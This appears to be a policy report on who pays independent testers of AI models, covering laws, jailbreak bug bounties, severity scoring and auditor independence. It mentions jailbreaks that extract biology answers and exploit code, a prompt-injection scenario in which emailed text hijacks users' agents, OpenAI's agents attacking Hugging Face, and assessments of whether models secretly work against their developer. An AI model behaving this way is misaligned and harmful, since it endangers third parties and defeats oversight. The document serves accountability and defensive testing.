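- **Lawsuits.** Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. This would encourage organisations to apply, but a careless IVO would have little to fear except losing its licence.
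- **Government skill.** Officials would have to judge whether an applicant's tests are any good. Licensing reduces the number of expert testers the government needs, but it still needs some.

The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws that place new duties on developers about risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to BillTrack50. That could end the Illinois audits. The federal system would be stricter for the biggest developers, but if a later administration licensed weak IVOs, states would have less power to compensate with stronger rules of their own.

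### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It adds no regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The companies promise to monitor their models "during training and deployment" and to set up an internal team that checks the monitoring. They also promise to work with an outside auditor or evaluator and to have an independent board committee receive the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the wording.

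The accord's promise to monitor during deployment is useful, because Trump's order in June was about access before release. But the accord doesn't name an auditor or a common method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and each company can choose an evaluator it likes. CNBC reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". A company that broke it would risk embarrassment but not a fine. The accord says it "may make sense" to put the steps into law later.

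### The rules side by side

| Rule and status | Does the duty continue after release? | Does it require outside testing? | Who pays? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice (in force) | Yes | The Act doesn't; the Code does for signatories, with exceptions | Not stated, but signatories give evaluators free access after release | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
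| EU AI Act, Article 72 (high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 and August 2028) | Yes, for the system's lifetime | No | The supplier, which runs the monitoring | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315 (signed; in effect from January 2027, audits from January 2028) | Yes | An outside audit, but no testing of the model | The developer, which hires the auditor | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
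| New York RAISE Act (signed; in effect from January 2027) | Yes, through incident reports | No | No outside testing to pay for | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (signed September 2026; IVO criteria due by January 2028) | No duty on developers | No | The assessed company may pay an IVO | None for developers under SB 813; an IVO can lose its status |
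| FRONTIER Act (proposed; in committee in September 2026) | Yes | Yes, an IVO for the largest developers, which proposes its own methods | The developer, which hires the auditor and the IVO | $1 million per violation per day; for breaking an emergency order, $10 million and 10 years in prison |
| White House accord (signed September 2026; voluntary) | Yes | An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls | Not stated | None |

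The penalties differ far more than the duties do. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of $10 billion is $300 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, one violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million. A first violation in Illinois costs at most $1 million, less than the $5 million testing programme in the earlier example. The Illinois attorney general might count several violations, and a company would also care about its reputation, but the fine alone gives a rich developer little reason to comply.

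Where a rule requires outside checks, the developer nearly always hires the checker, so lawmakers have largely accepted that the developer should pay. They have given much less attention to who chooses the checker. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that Illinois also charges large developers proportional fees, but these cover the state's administration of the act, not the audits.

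The American rules are also mostly about disasters. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An IVO could therefore give a good report to a company whose chatbot praises self-starvation, because that harms people one at a time. BillTrack50 notes that the FRONTIER Act would leave states their powers over consumer protection and the protection of minors, so a state could probably still require regular outside testing of how chatbots treat children.

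## What do developers pay for now?

No law yet requires developers to pay outsiders to attack a chatbot already on sale, so each company decides what to pay for. In August 2024 no technology company had a formal way to pay independent researchers for finding safety flaws in a chatbot's replies, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Since then OpenAI and Anthropic have begun paying for one kind of flaw, a universal jailbreak that gets a model to answer dangerous questions about biology. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any bounty programmes they run.

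### Staff and hired testers

Companies publish little about the people they employ to attack their own products. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cyber safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams. Anthropic also says that expert researchers continue to red-team the model, and that it is creating a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It gives no head count or budget, so it is unclear how many people the doubling added.

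OpenAI has a red-teaming network whose members sign NDAs, and developers also bring in organisations such as FAR.AI. Gleave reports that the companies listen to FAR.AI's findings but dispute how severe a flaw is, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI needs these companies' cooperation to see unreleased models, so Gleave has some reason to understate his complaints.

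Bounties have published terms, which makes them easier to compare. The table gives the position in summer 2026.

| Company | Bounty for jailbreaks | Who may take part | May the finder publish? | Where other jailbreak reports go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biology only, up to $50,000 | Applicants whom OpenAI accepts | No, an NDA covers all findings | Occasional private campaigns on other harms |
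| Anthropic | Biology only, up to $35,000 | Applicants whom Anthropic accepts | Only with Anthropic's consent | An unpaid programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, and an email address |
| Google | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Feedback buttons inside the product |
| Meta | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | No clear route, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
| SpaceXAI | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | An email address |

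### One submission, from application to payment

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out most of the steps a tester goes through:

1. The tester fills in an application form, which Anthropic accepts all year round. Anthropic alone decides whom to admit, and the programme page lists no criteria.
2. The tester signs an NDA and joins through HackerOne.
3. Anthropic gives the tester free access to a version of its most advanced model with the safeguards that customers get. It also hands over a confidential set of harmful questions about biology, which Anthropic alone chooses.
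4. The tester looks for one technique that gets detailed answers across the questions, and can report it at any time.
5. Anthropic marks the answers for detail and accuracy against an internal rubric, at its "sole criteria and discretion". It also decides whether the technique is new, and only Anthropic knows what other testers have already sent in.
6. Anthropic decides how much to pay, on a sliding scale that ends at $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak.
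7. Afterwards the tester may say that the programme exists and that they took part. They need Anthropic's express consent to reveal the jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. Anthropic may keep and publish the tester's data indefinitely.

The page mentions no way to appeal a grade. Suppose a biologist expects to need 200 hours for a one-in-ten chance at the full reward. The expected pay is $17.50 an hour, or $8.75 if the graders award half marks. An expert who could earn more elsewhere therefore has to trust the graders a good deal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their rubrics and let an independent expert hear appeals.

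OpenAI's programme is similar but has used a stricter test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which took applications from 23 April to 22 June, offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got answers to all five of its questions without triggering moderation. It covered GPT-5.5 only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application, so a jailbreak that worked only in ChatGPT didn't count. Anyone who found a different universal jailbreak after the winner could receive only a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion. Anthropic pays for each new technique, which seems better because it gives later finders a reason to report.

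In July OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme, doubled the reward to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6. Testing of GPT-5.5 was to end on 27 July. OpenAI didn't say in the announcement whether anyone had won the earlier prize.

### Flaws that earn nothing

OpenAI (2026) also opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March. It covers harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions, but not jailbreaks. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI's staff assess the reports.

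Under this programme, OpenAI pays for an attack in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent only if the attack works at least half the time. This rule is hard to defend. If an attacker emails such text to 1,000 people whose agents read their mail, and it works on one in ten, the attacker controls 100 agents through a flaw that doesn't qualify for payment.

Companies do need flaws that they can reproduce. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, staff who can't reproduce a report don't know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the flaw appears about once in every hundred tries. But a script can often make 299 attempts quickly, and that many attempts give a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-hundred flaw at least once. A 50% threshold is therefore much higher than reproduction requires, at least for attacks that a script can repeat.

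None of these programmes clearly covers a chatbot that praises self-starvation. Anthropic's bounty is about biology. OpenAI may reward a flaw outside its list, case by case, if the flaw leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The tester who got GPT-4o to celebrate hunger could have shown the harm but would have struggled to propose a fix, because only OpenAI knew which training signals it had changed. Companies still depend mainly on their own staff and on unpaid complaints to find the everyday harms of consumer chatbots.

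Anthropic also treats jailbreaks differently from ordinary security flaws. In its HackerOne policy, dated May 2026, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of security flaws within three business days. It leaves jailbreaks out of scope and asks people to email them in, with no mention of a reward. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak involving weapons of mass destruction. That is a little too strong for Anthropic, which has an address for such reports, though it may be of little use without a promised reply. Barton-Cooper's email to SpaceXAI about a chemical weapon also went to the official address.

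### Why Google doesn't buy jailbreaks

Google runs a large bounty programme and has explained more fully than its competitors why it excludes jailbreaks. In its 2024 post, it gave several reasons, some stronger than others.

Google argued that a jailbreak's effect on users is hard to assess because it typically affects only the session of the user who typed it. This is a fair point when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but not when the chatbot gives instructions for building a weapon, because the people at risk are outside the session.

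Google also pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks with different wording exploit the same flaw. OpenAI avoided this problem in its GPT-5.5 bounty by reserving the main prize for the first success, and Anthropic avoids it by deciding for itself what is new. Both methods work, but they give the company more discretion.

Google's best argument against paying for jailbreaks is that a model may have an infinite number of them, and blocking them all may be infeasible. This explains why an open offer to buy any jailbreak could be expensive and never-ending. But a company can benefit from learning about the worst flaws without fixing every one. Anthropic agrees that no model is likely to be fully robust, but still pays for universal jailbreaks.

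Google acknowledged that jailbreaks do harm and said it planned grants for selected researchers to study them. When it launched an AI reward programme in 2025, it still excluded jailbreaks, saying that a reward programme was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", as SecurityWeek reported. The new programme pays up to $30,000 for security flaws, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

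Google asks people to report jailbreaks through the product instead. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could give a reply a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but they got no acknowledgement and couldn't track the report. Google warned on a separate legal form that it might take no action. Neither option let them describe the method behind the jailbreak, so Google would have received one bad answer but not the technique that could produce thousands more. Google could fix these problems without paying bounties.

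OpenAI once made much the same argument as Google. In 2023 it excluded problems with its models from its bug bounty because they were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. It now pays $50,000 for one kind of jailbreak, so it evidently decided a narrow bounty could work.

### Anthropic's unpaid cyber programme

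Anthropic set up its reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks after suspending Fable 5 in June. Amazon researchers had found a way to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government's order barred only foreign nationals from using the model, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

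Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. It reported that every model it tested, including at least eight weaker or rival ones, could produce the same exploit code. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before, so programmers bear part of the burden of this repair.

The new programme opened when Fable 5 returned. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak for the model through HackerOne without signing an NDA, but finders are not paid. They may publish once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

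Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this channel is so much more open than the one for biology because of outside pressure, not the severity of the risk. The timing supports this. But another possible reason is that much cyber knowledge also helps defenders, which is less true of detailed answers about biological weapons.

The cyber programme's lack of payment is odd, given Anthropic's own views. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the company has written that a malicious researcher may have an incentive to sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate and well-paid channels.

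### A scale for severity

The dispute over Fable 5 was hard to settle partly because nobody had an agreed way to rate a jailbreak. Ordinary software has one, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score four things:

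- Capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth, or how many different attacks the same technique helps with.
- Ease of weaponisation, or how little work it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0, and the process ends. Otherwise the graders add up the scores to get a level. They can raise that level, for example if no repair is likely soon, but they can't lower it. This removes one way for a company to play down a flaw, though a company grading its own product could still choose low initial scores.

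Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a very serious software vulnerability from December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find it then, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

That is sensible for one old vulnerability, but it could understate the danger when several companies' models share a flaw. Suppose three chatbots will already help someone break into a clinic. A jailbreak that makes a fourth do the same gets a low score because it adds little to what attackers can do. The same reasoning applies to each of the other three, so all four flaws get a low priority even though the clinic is in serious danger. A grader could avoid this by also scoring each flaw as if the other models had been fixed.

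If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would probably have scored low too, because weaker models could do the same thing. That score may be correct, and Amazon helped with the framework. But Anthropic lost nineteen days of business over the finding, so someone other than Anthropic should check the score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the framework and want other developers to join in and extend it beyond cyberattacks.

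### Secrecy and reputation

A researcher who finds a jailbreak can currently be paid for it or be free to publish it, but no programme at these five companies offers both. The biology bounties require NDAs, and Anthropic's cyber programme pays no reward. Google's bounty rules are more relaxed about publication ("we buy bugs, not silence"), but the programme doesn't pay for jailbreaks.

There is a good case for some secrecy about jailbreaks, because anyone can copy one from a social media post and use it within minutes, while the developer needs time to block it. Anthropic took about two weeks to respond to Amazon's technique, while the government was watching. If a jailbreak also works on other companies' models, those companies need time to block it too.

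This argument supports a delay, but the companies' NDAs have no end date. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets deadlines for publishing flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software. From January 2027, when these deadlines replace an earlier limit of 90 days, the company aims to publish the most serious flaws 30 days after reporting them and the rest after 45 days, or sooner if a repair comes out first. It generally waits 30 days after a repair before giving full technical details. A jailbreak found through Anthropic's own bounty programme can stay secret forever, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

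Anthropic could reasonably reply that jailbreaks differ from software flaws. A software patch usually closes a particular hole, whereas a blocked jailbreak may work again with a few changes, and a full account of it might teach attackers how the classifiers work. That is a good reason to withhold the exact prompts and the model's harmful answers, but a much weaker reason to stop a tester from saying, a year later, that they got past the safeguards and that the fix took six weeks.

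Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose roughly the same limit. They accept NDAs that cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but want testers to be able to describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed period. They also want NDAs to let testers inform governments and other affected developers. It isn't clear that the present terms allow a tester who sells OpenAI a jailbreak to warn Anthropic that it also works on Claude.

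Barton-Cooper and Gleave also argue that the NDAs mostly protect the companies' reputations. Developers do have an incentive to use them that way, because they like to advertise that their models have withstood outside attacks. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't give an example of a company that refused consent to publish to avoid embarrassment, and Anthropic has let HackerOne publicise a contest in which testers beat its safeguards. The evidence fits about as well with a simpler explanation, that lawyers wrote broad contracts and nobody had a strong reason to narrow them. Whatever the motive, the NDAs keep the public and policymakers from learning how often the safeguards fail or how quickly companies repair them.

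NDAs may also reduce the number of testers. Users of Hacker News, a technology forum, complained about the terms of the GPT-5.5 bounty. One wrote that the work was in their area but "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". A few comments can't show how many skilled people stayed away. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it when they may not get paid.

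### What the bounties have found and cost

The best-documented safety bounty is a contest that Anthropic ran from 3 to 10 February 2025, using a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with new safeguards. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 researchers held more than 300,000 chats with it. Four teams earned $55,000 between them for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks, so the safeguards were difficult but possible to beat. The contest shows how the safeguards performed under attack in a demonstration, not how a product performed in ordinary use.

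The reward averaged about $162 per participant. HackerOne doesn't report total hours, but if each participant had worked one eight-hour day, the average would have been about $20 an hour. Most participants received nothing. For Anthropic, this was a cheap way to test a safeguard. Gray Swan's contest paid far less for each success, but there a success meant one harmful action by an agent, not a technique that worked across many questions.

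A few days after it opened, OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty had paid two rewards averaging $500, according to the technology news site DIGIT. OpenAI's older bounty for ordinary security flaws had by then paid 417 rewards. The average reward was $786 in mid-2023 and $591 in early 2026, so the older bounty has probably paid around $250,000 to $330,000 in total over three years.

In the first year of its AI bounties, Google received more than 140 reports and paid more than $50,000, and about one report in six led to a change in a product. By autumn 2025 the total paid had passed $430,000. A single invitation-only event in Tokyo that April paid $400,000 for just over 70 reports, according to Cyber Security News, so it may account for nearly all the increase. The event paid an average of up to about $5,700 per report, compared with roughly $360 in the first year. Inviting skilled people and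 paying them well seems to have brought in more valuable reports, though Google may also have raised its rates. Google paid more than $17 million in bounties across all its products in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

None of these sums is a company's total spending on testing its AI products after release. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programme pages list maximum rewards, but not total payouts or budgets for staff and hired testers. Google's figures are for bounties that exclude jailbreaks. These figures could be the same whether a developer spent $1 million or $50 million a year on this work, so it is hard to judge whether a law requiring a $5 million programme would change anything at a large company.

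### The Summer 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit, has published grades for developers' safety practices since 2024, set by a panel of outside experts on AI and governance. For the Summer 2026 Safety Index, FLI also looked at how each company handles bug bounties and reports from outsiders. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got C+ for risk assessment, Meta got D+ and SpaceXAI got D-. A C+ indicates "little external input" and "uneven validity or elicitation", meaning that the tests don't reliably bring out what a model can do.

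The grades are expert opinions, and risk assessment covers much more than testing after release. Google got the same grade as the two companies that pay for jailbreaks, so a buyer would learn more from the bounty pages about which developers pay outsiders to attack their finished products.

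## Can a tester be independent of the company that pays?

OpenAI and Anthropic grade the jailbreaks they buy, so a tester's pay depends on the company's opinion of the work. The same problem arises on a larger scale when a company pays outsiders to examine its models and safety practices. Even a tester who charges nothing may depend on the company for access, permission to publish and perhaps a future job.

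### How an honest tester can become biased

Testing an AI model takes a lot of judgement. Suppose a tester reads 1,000 replies and finds 50 clear failures and 60 borderline ones. The failure rate is 11% if the tester counts the borderline replies as failures and 5% if not, and either figure would be honest. Borderline cases are common. The clinicians who graded ChatGPT's mental health replies for OpenAI disagreed with one another about a quarter of the time.

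A tester who hopes to win the next contract has a reason to prefer 5%. Credit ratings provide some evidence of this. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

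A company can also influence testers through access. It can give a friendly tester an early version of its next model and a critical tester only a week's notice.

A company that controls publication can mislead the public even if every tester is honest. Suppose it hires ten testers, and four of them find something serious. If the company doesn't let those four publish, the public sees only six reports, none with serious findings.

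The prospect of a later job with the developer is the hardest influence to see. AI testing is a small field, and developers usually pay better than non-profits, so a tester may be examining a future employer without either side mentioning it.

Several of these pressures were present at Enron, a US energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and about $27 million from selling it other services. Some of Enron's finance staff had also come from Andersen. The other services more than doubled what Andersen stood to lose by upsetting its client, though that doesn't prove they caused the bad audits. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the other services that auditors could sell to companies they audit. It also set up a body to decide who may audit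 public companies and to fine those who do it badly. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt this, and companies still pay their own auditors.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo and her colleagues ran one of the few experiments on what happens when the company stops choosing and paying its auditor. Gujarat, a state in western India, has required its dirtier factories to have a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The factory hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution control board. The rules already barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the board could take away the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. But the board thought the reports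 were too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory review.

The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers picked 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
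2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the measurements. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than proper measurements would usually have cost.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of each auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

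Near the end, the colleges also checked some factories in the old system, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported 7% of these factories over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% over it. Auditors reported 73% of their particle readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory within the limit.

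The new system cut that figure by about 80%, to roughly 5%. The auditors still weren't perfectly honest, since they put 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules. Some management researchers had argued that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial, but if that were the whole explanation, changing who paid and who checked would have made little difference.

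About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few factories with extreme readings accounted for much of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11, though they had other evidence that those readings were genuine.

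The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because only the dirtiest factories cleaned up. Honest reports probably reduced pollution there because the board was likely to act on them. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the factory or cut off its electricity more than 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time for factories at up to one and a half times the limit.

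The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of each one. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began in the second year, but only at factories in the new system, which is separate evidence that the bonus had an effect. Duflo and colleagues estimate, very tentatively, that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warn that the results might weaken over time, for example if the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

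### Which parts would work for AI?

Having someone other than the company choose the tester should work well for AI too. Testers would have no incentive to build a reputation for leniency, because it would no longer bring them work. The main difficulty is that only a handful of organisations can examine the most capable AI models, whereas Gujarat had at least 34 audit firms in each year of the experiment. A tester also needs time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex settings, an auditor might stay with a company for longer than a year.

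A fixed fee paid by someone other than the company would also be easy to copy. The fee has to cover the cost of a proper test, since Gujarat's factories had pushed the price of an audit below the cost of doing one. An AI developer that picks the lowest bid could end up with a tester who runs a few hundred prompts and finds nothing.

Having a second tester repeat the first one's work is harder for AI products than for factory emissions. Two laboratories that measure emissions from the same chimney should get similar numbers, so a large difference suggests that one of them is wrong. But two careful red teams may find different flaws in the same chatbot. A second team can rerun a fixed set of questions or confirm a jailbreak that the first team reported, but it can't easily tell whether a report of no flaws was honest.

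One possible answer comes from a 2012 theoretical paper by David Rahman, which Duflo and colleagues cite. In his scheme, the employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For a chatbot, the developer could switch off one safeguard in the testers' accounts at the request of whoever appointed the testers. Testers who didn't report the missing safeguard would be either careless or lenient, and either is a good reason to replace them. An accuracy bonus could also depend on whether testers report these planted flaws. A bonus for every flaw would be worse, because it would reward testers for reporting many trivial ones.

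The penalties may be the hardest part to reproduce. A Gujarat factory risked losing its electricity, but no agency routinely punishes a developer whose chatbot flatters people in distress. Courts may impose some penalties. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general alleged that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". But lawsuits like this are slow and uncertain, so for now a tester's report mostly affects a company through bad publicity.

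Factories in Gujarat were also legally required to be audited, while the AI companies' arrangements are voluntary. Even so, roughly 30% of eligible factories filed no audit in each year of the experiment, under either system. Paying testers in a better way therefore doesn't stop companies from avoiding testing.

### Anthropic pays Accenture

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Six days later Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting company Accenture as a partner. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will red-team Anthropic's models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their makers intend. Its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least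 $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of work, but that figure doesn't show how much Anthropic will pay Accenture.

Accenture is also a large customer and business partner of Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) announced in December 2025 that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, its AI model, and that the two companies were forming a joint business group. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that no customer has a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

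The AI Evaluator Forum's letter on embedded evaluators, signed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among others, came out on the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter set three minimum conditions. AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business.

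Anthropic uses a looser test. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, states that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well pass. Its revenue is about $70 billion a year, so even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture in fees, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of it. Enron was a much more important client to Andersen. (Accenture was itself once Andersen's consulting arm, but it broke away in 2000 and didn't audit Enron.)

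The researchers' condition is better, because Accenture probably has less at stake in the fee than in its business of helping other companies use Claude. If Faculty found a serious flaw in Claude, Accenture would have to explain it to clients who had bought Claude on its advice. But those clients would also blame Accenture if it missed the flaw, so it has some reason to look hard.

Accenture has a commercial deal with OpenAI similar to its deal with Anthropic, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025). ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will evaluate other developers too. Working with competitors makes Accenture less likely to favour Anthropic, but it could still be too gentle with all of them, since it sells services built on their products.

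Anthropic told reporters that it was funding the work directly because of its "importance and urgency", and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. That is a fair reason to start this way, since no such source exists yet. But until one does, Anthropic chooses its evaluator and presumably decides whether to renew the contract.

### METR takes no money from AI companies

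METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to stay independent of developers by refusing their money. Its funding comes mainly from donations by foundations and individuals, with some government money, including a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. It cannot accept donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction. In August 2026 METR reported raising around $71 million in commitments over six months, so a tester can refuse developers' money and still pay for a lot of work.

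METR still has ties to the companies it studies. They give it large amounts of free model access, and it has carried out pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. His concern has some basis. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder is Jaan Tallinn. Both men invested in Anthropic in 2021.

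A donor with shares in Anthropic might want METR to be lenient with Anthropic or hard on OpenAI. But METR has many donors, and none hires it for a particular assessment, so the pressure should be much weaker than it was on Gujarat's auditors. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports.

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team the same kind of access as an employee, and METR is to publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic had been discussing having METR use its own funds. Security companies quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* mostly welcomed the access, but one executive, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, objected that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He noted that Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank examiners, who work in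 larger teams. METR's team is also at Anthropic by invitation, whereas bank examiners have a legal right to enter the bank.

So far METR has been able to publish things that cause Anthropic some trouble. In November, METR's report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research led people in the field to call for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

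METR's work at OpenAI shows how much a company can limit a tester it doesn't pay. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site. OpenAI later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. METR doesn't accept money from AI companies, so OpenAI paid nothing for METR's share of the work. A larger budget would have paid for more people to read the records, but OpenAI would still have decided how many days they had on site.

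OpenAI also controlled what the public could learn from a pilot that METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, ran from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't reveal what it had redacted.

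METR had better terms for an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tells readers that it saw five passages missing from the public version of the report, and it tries to mark conclusions that rest on private evidence. METR took no money from either company, so its funding can't explain why readers learned more in one case than the other.

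### OpenAI's four assessors

On the day Amodei made his promise, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also pledged to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research and METR evaluate AI models, Transluce builds tools for examining them, and Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on Substack, collected the terms.

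| Assessor | What it examines | Length | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with a team of six | OpenAI approves which staff it may talk to and can ask for redactions |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Not reported | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
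| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Not reported | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

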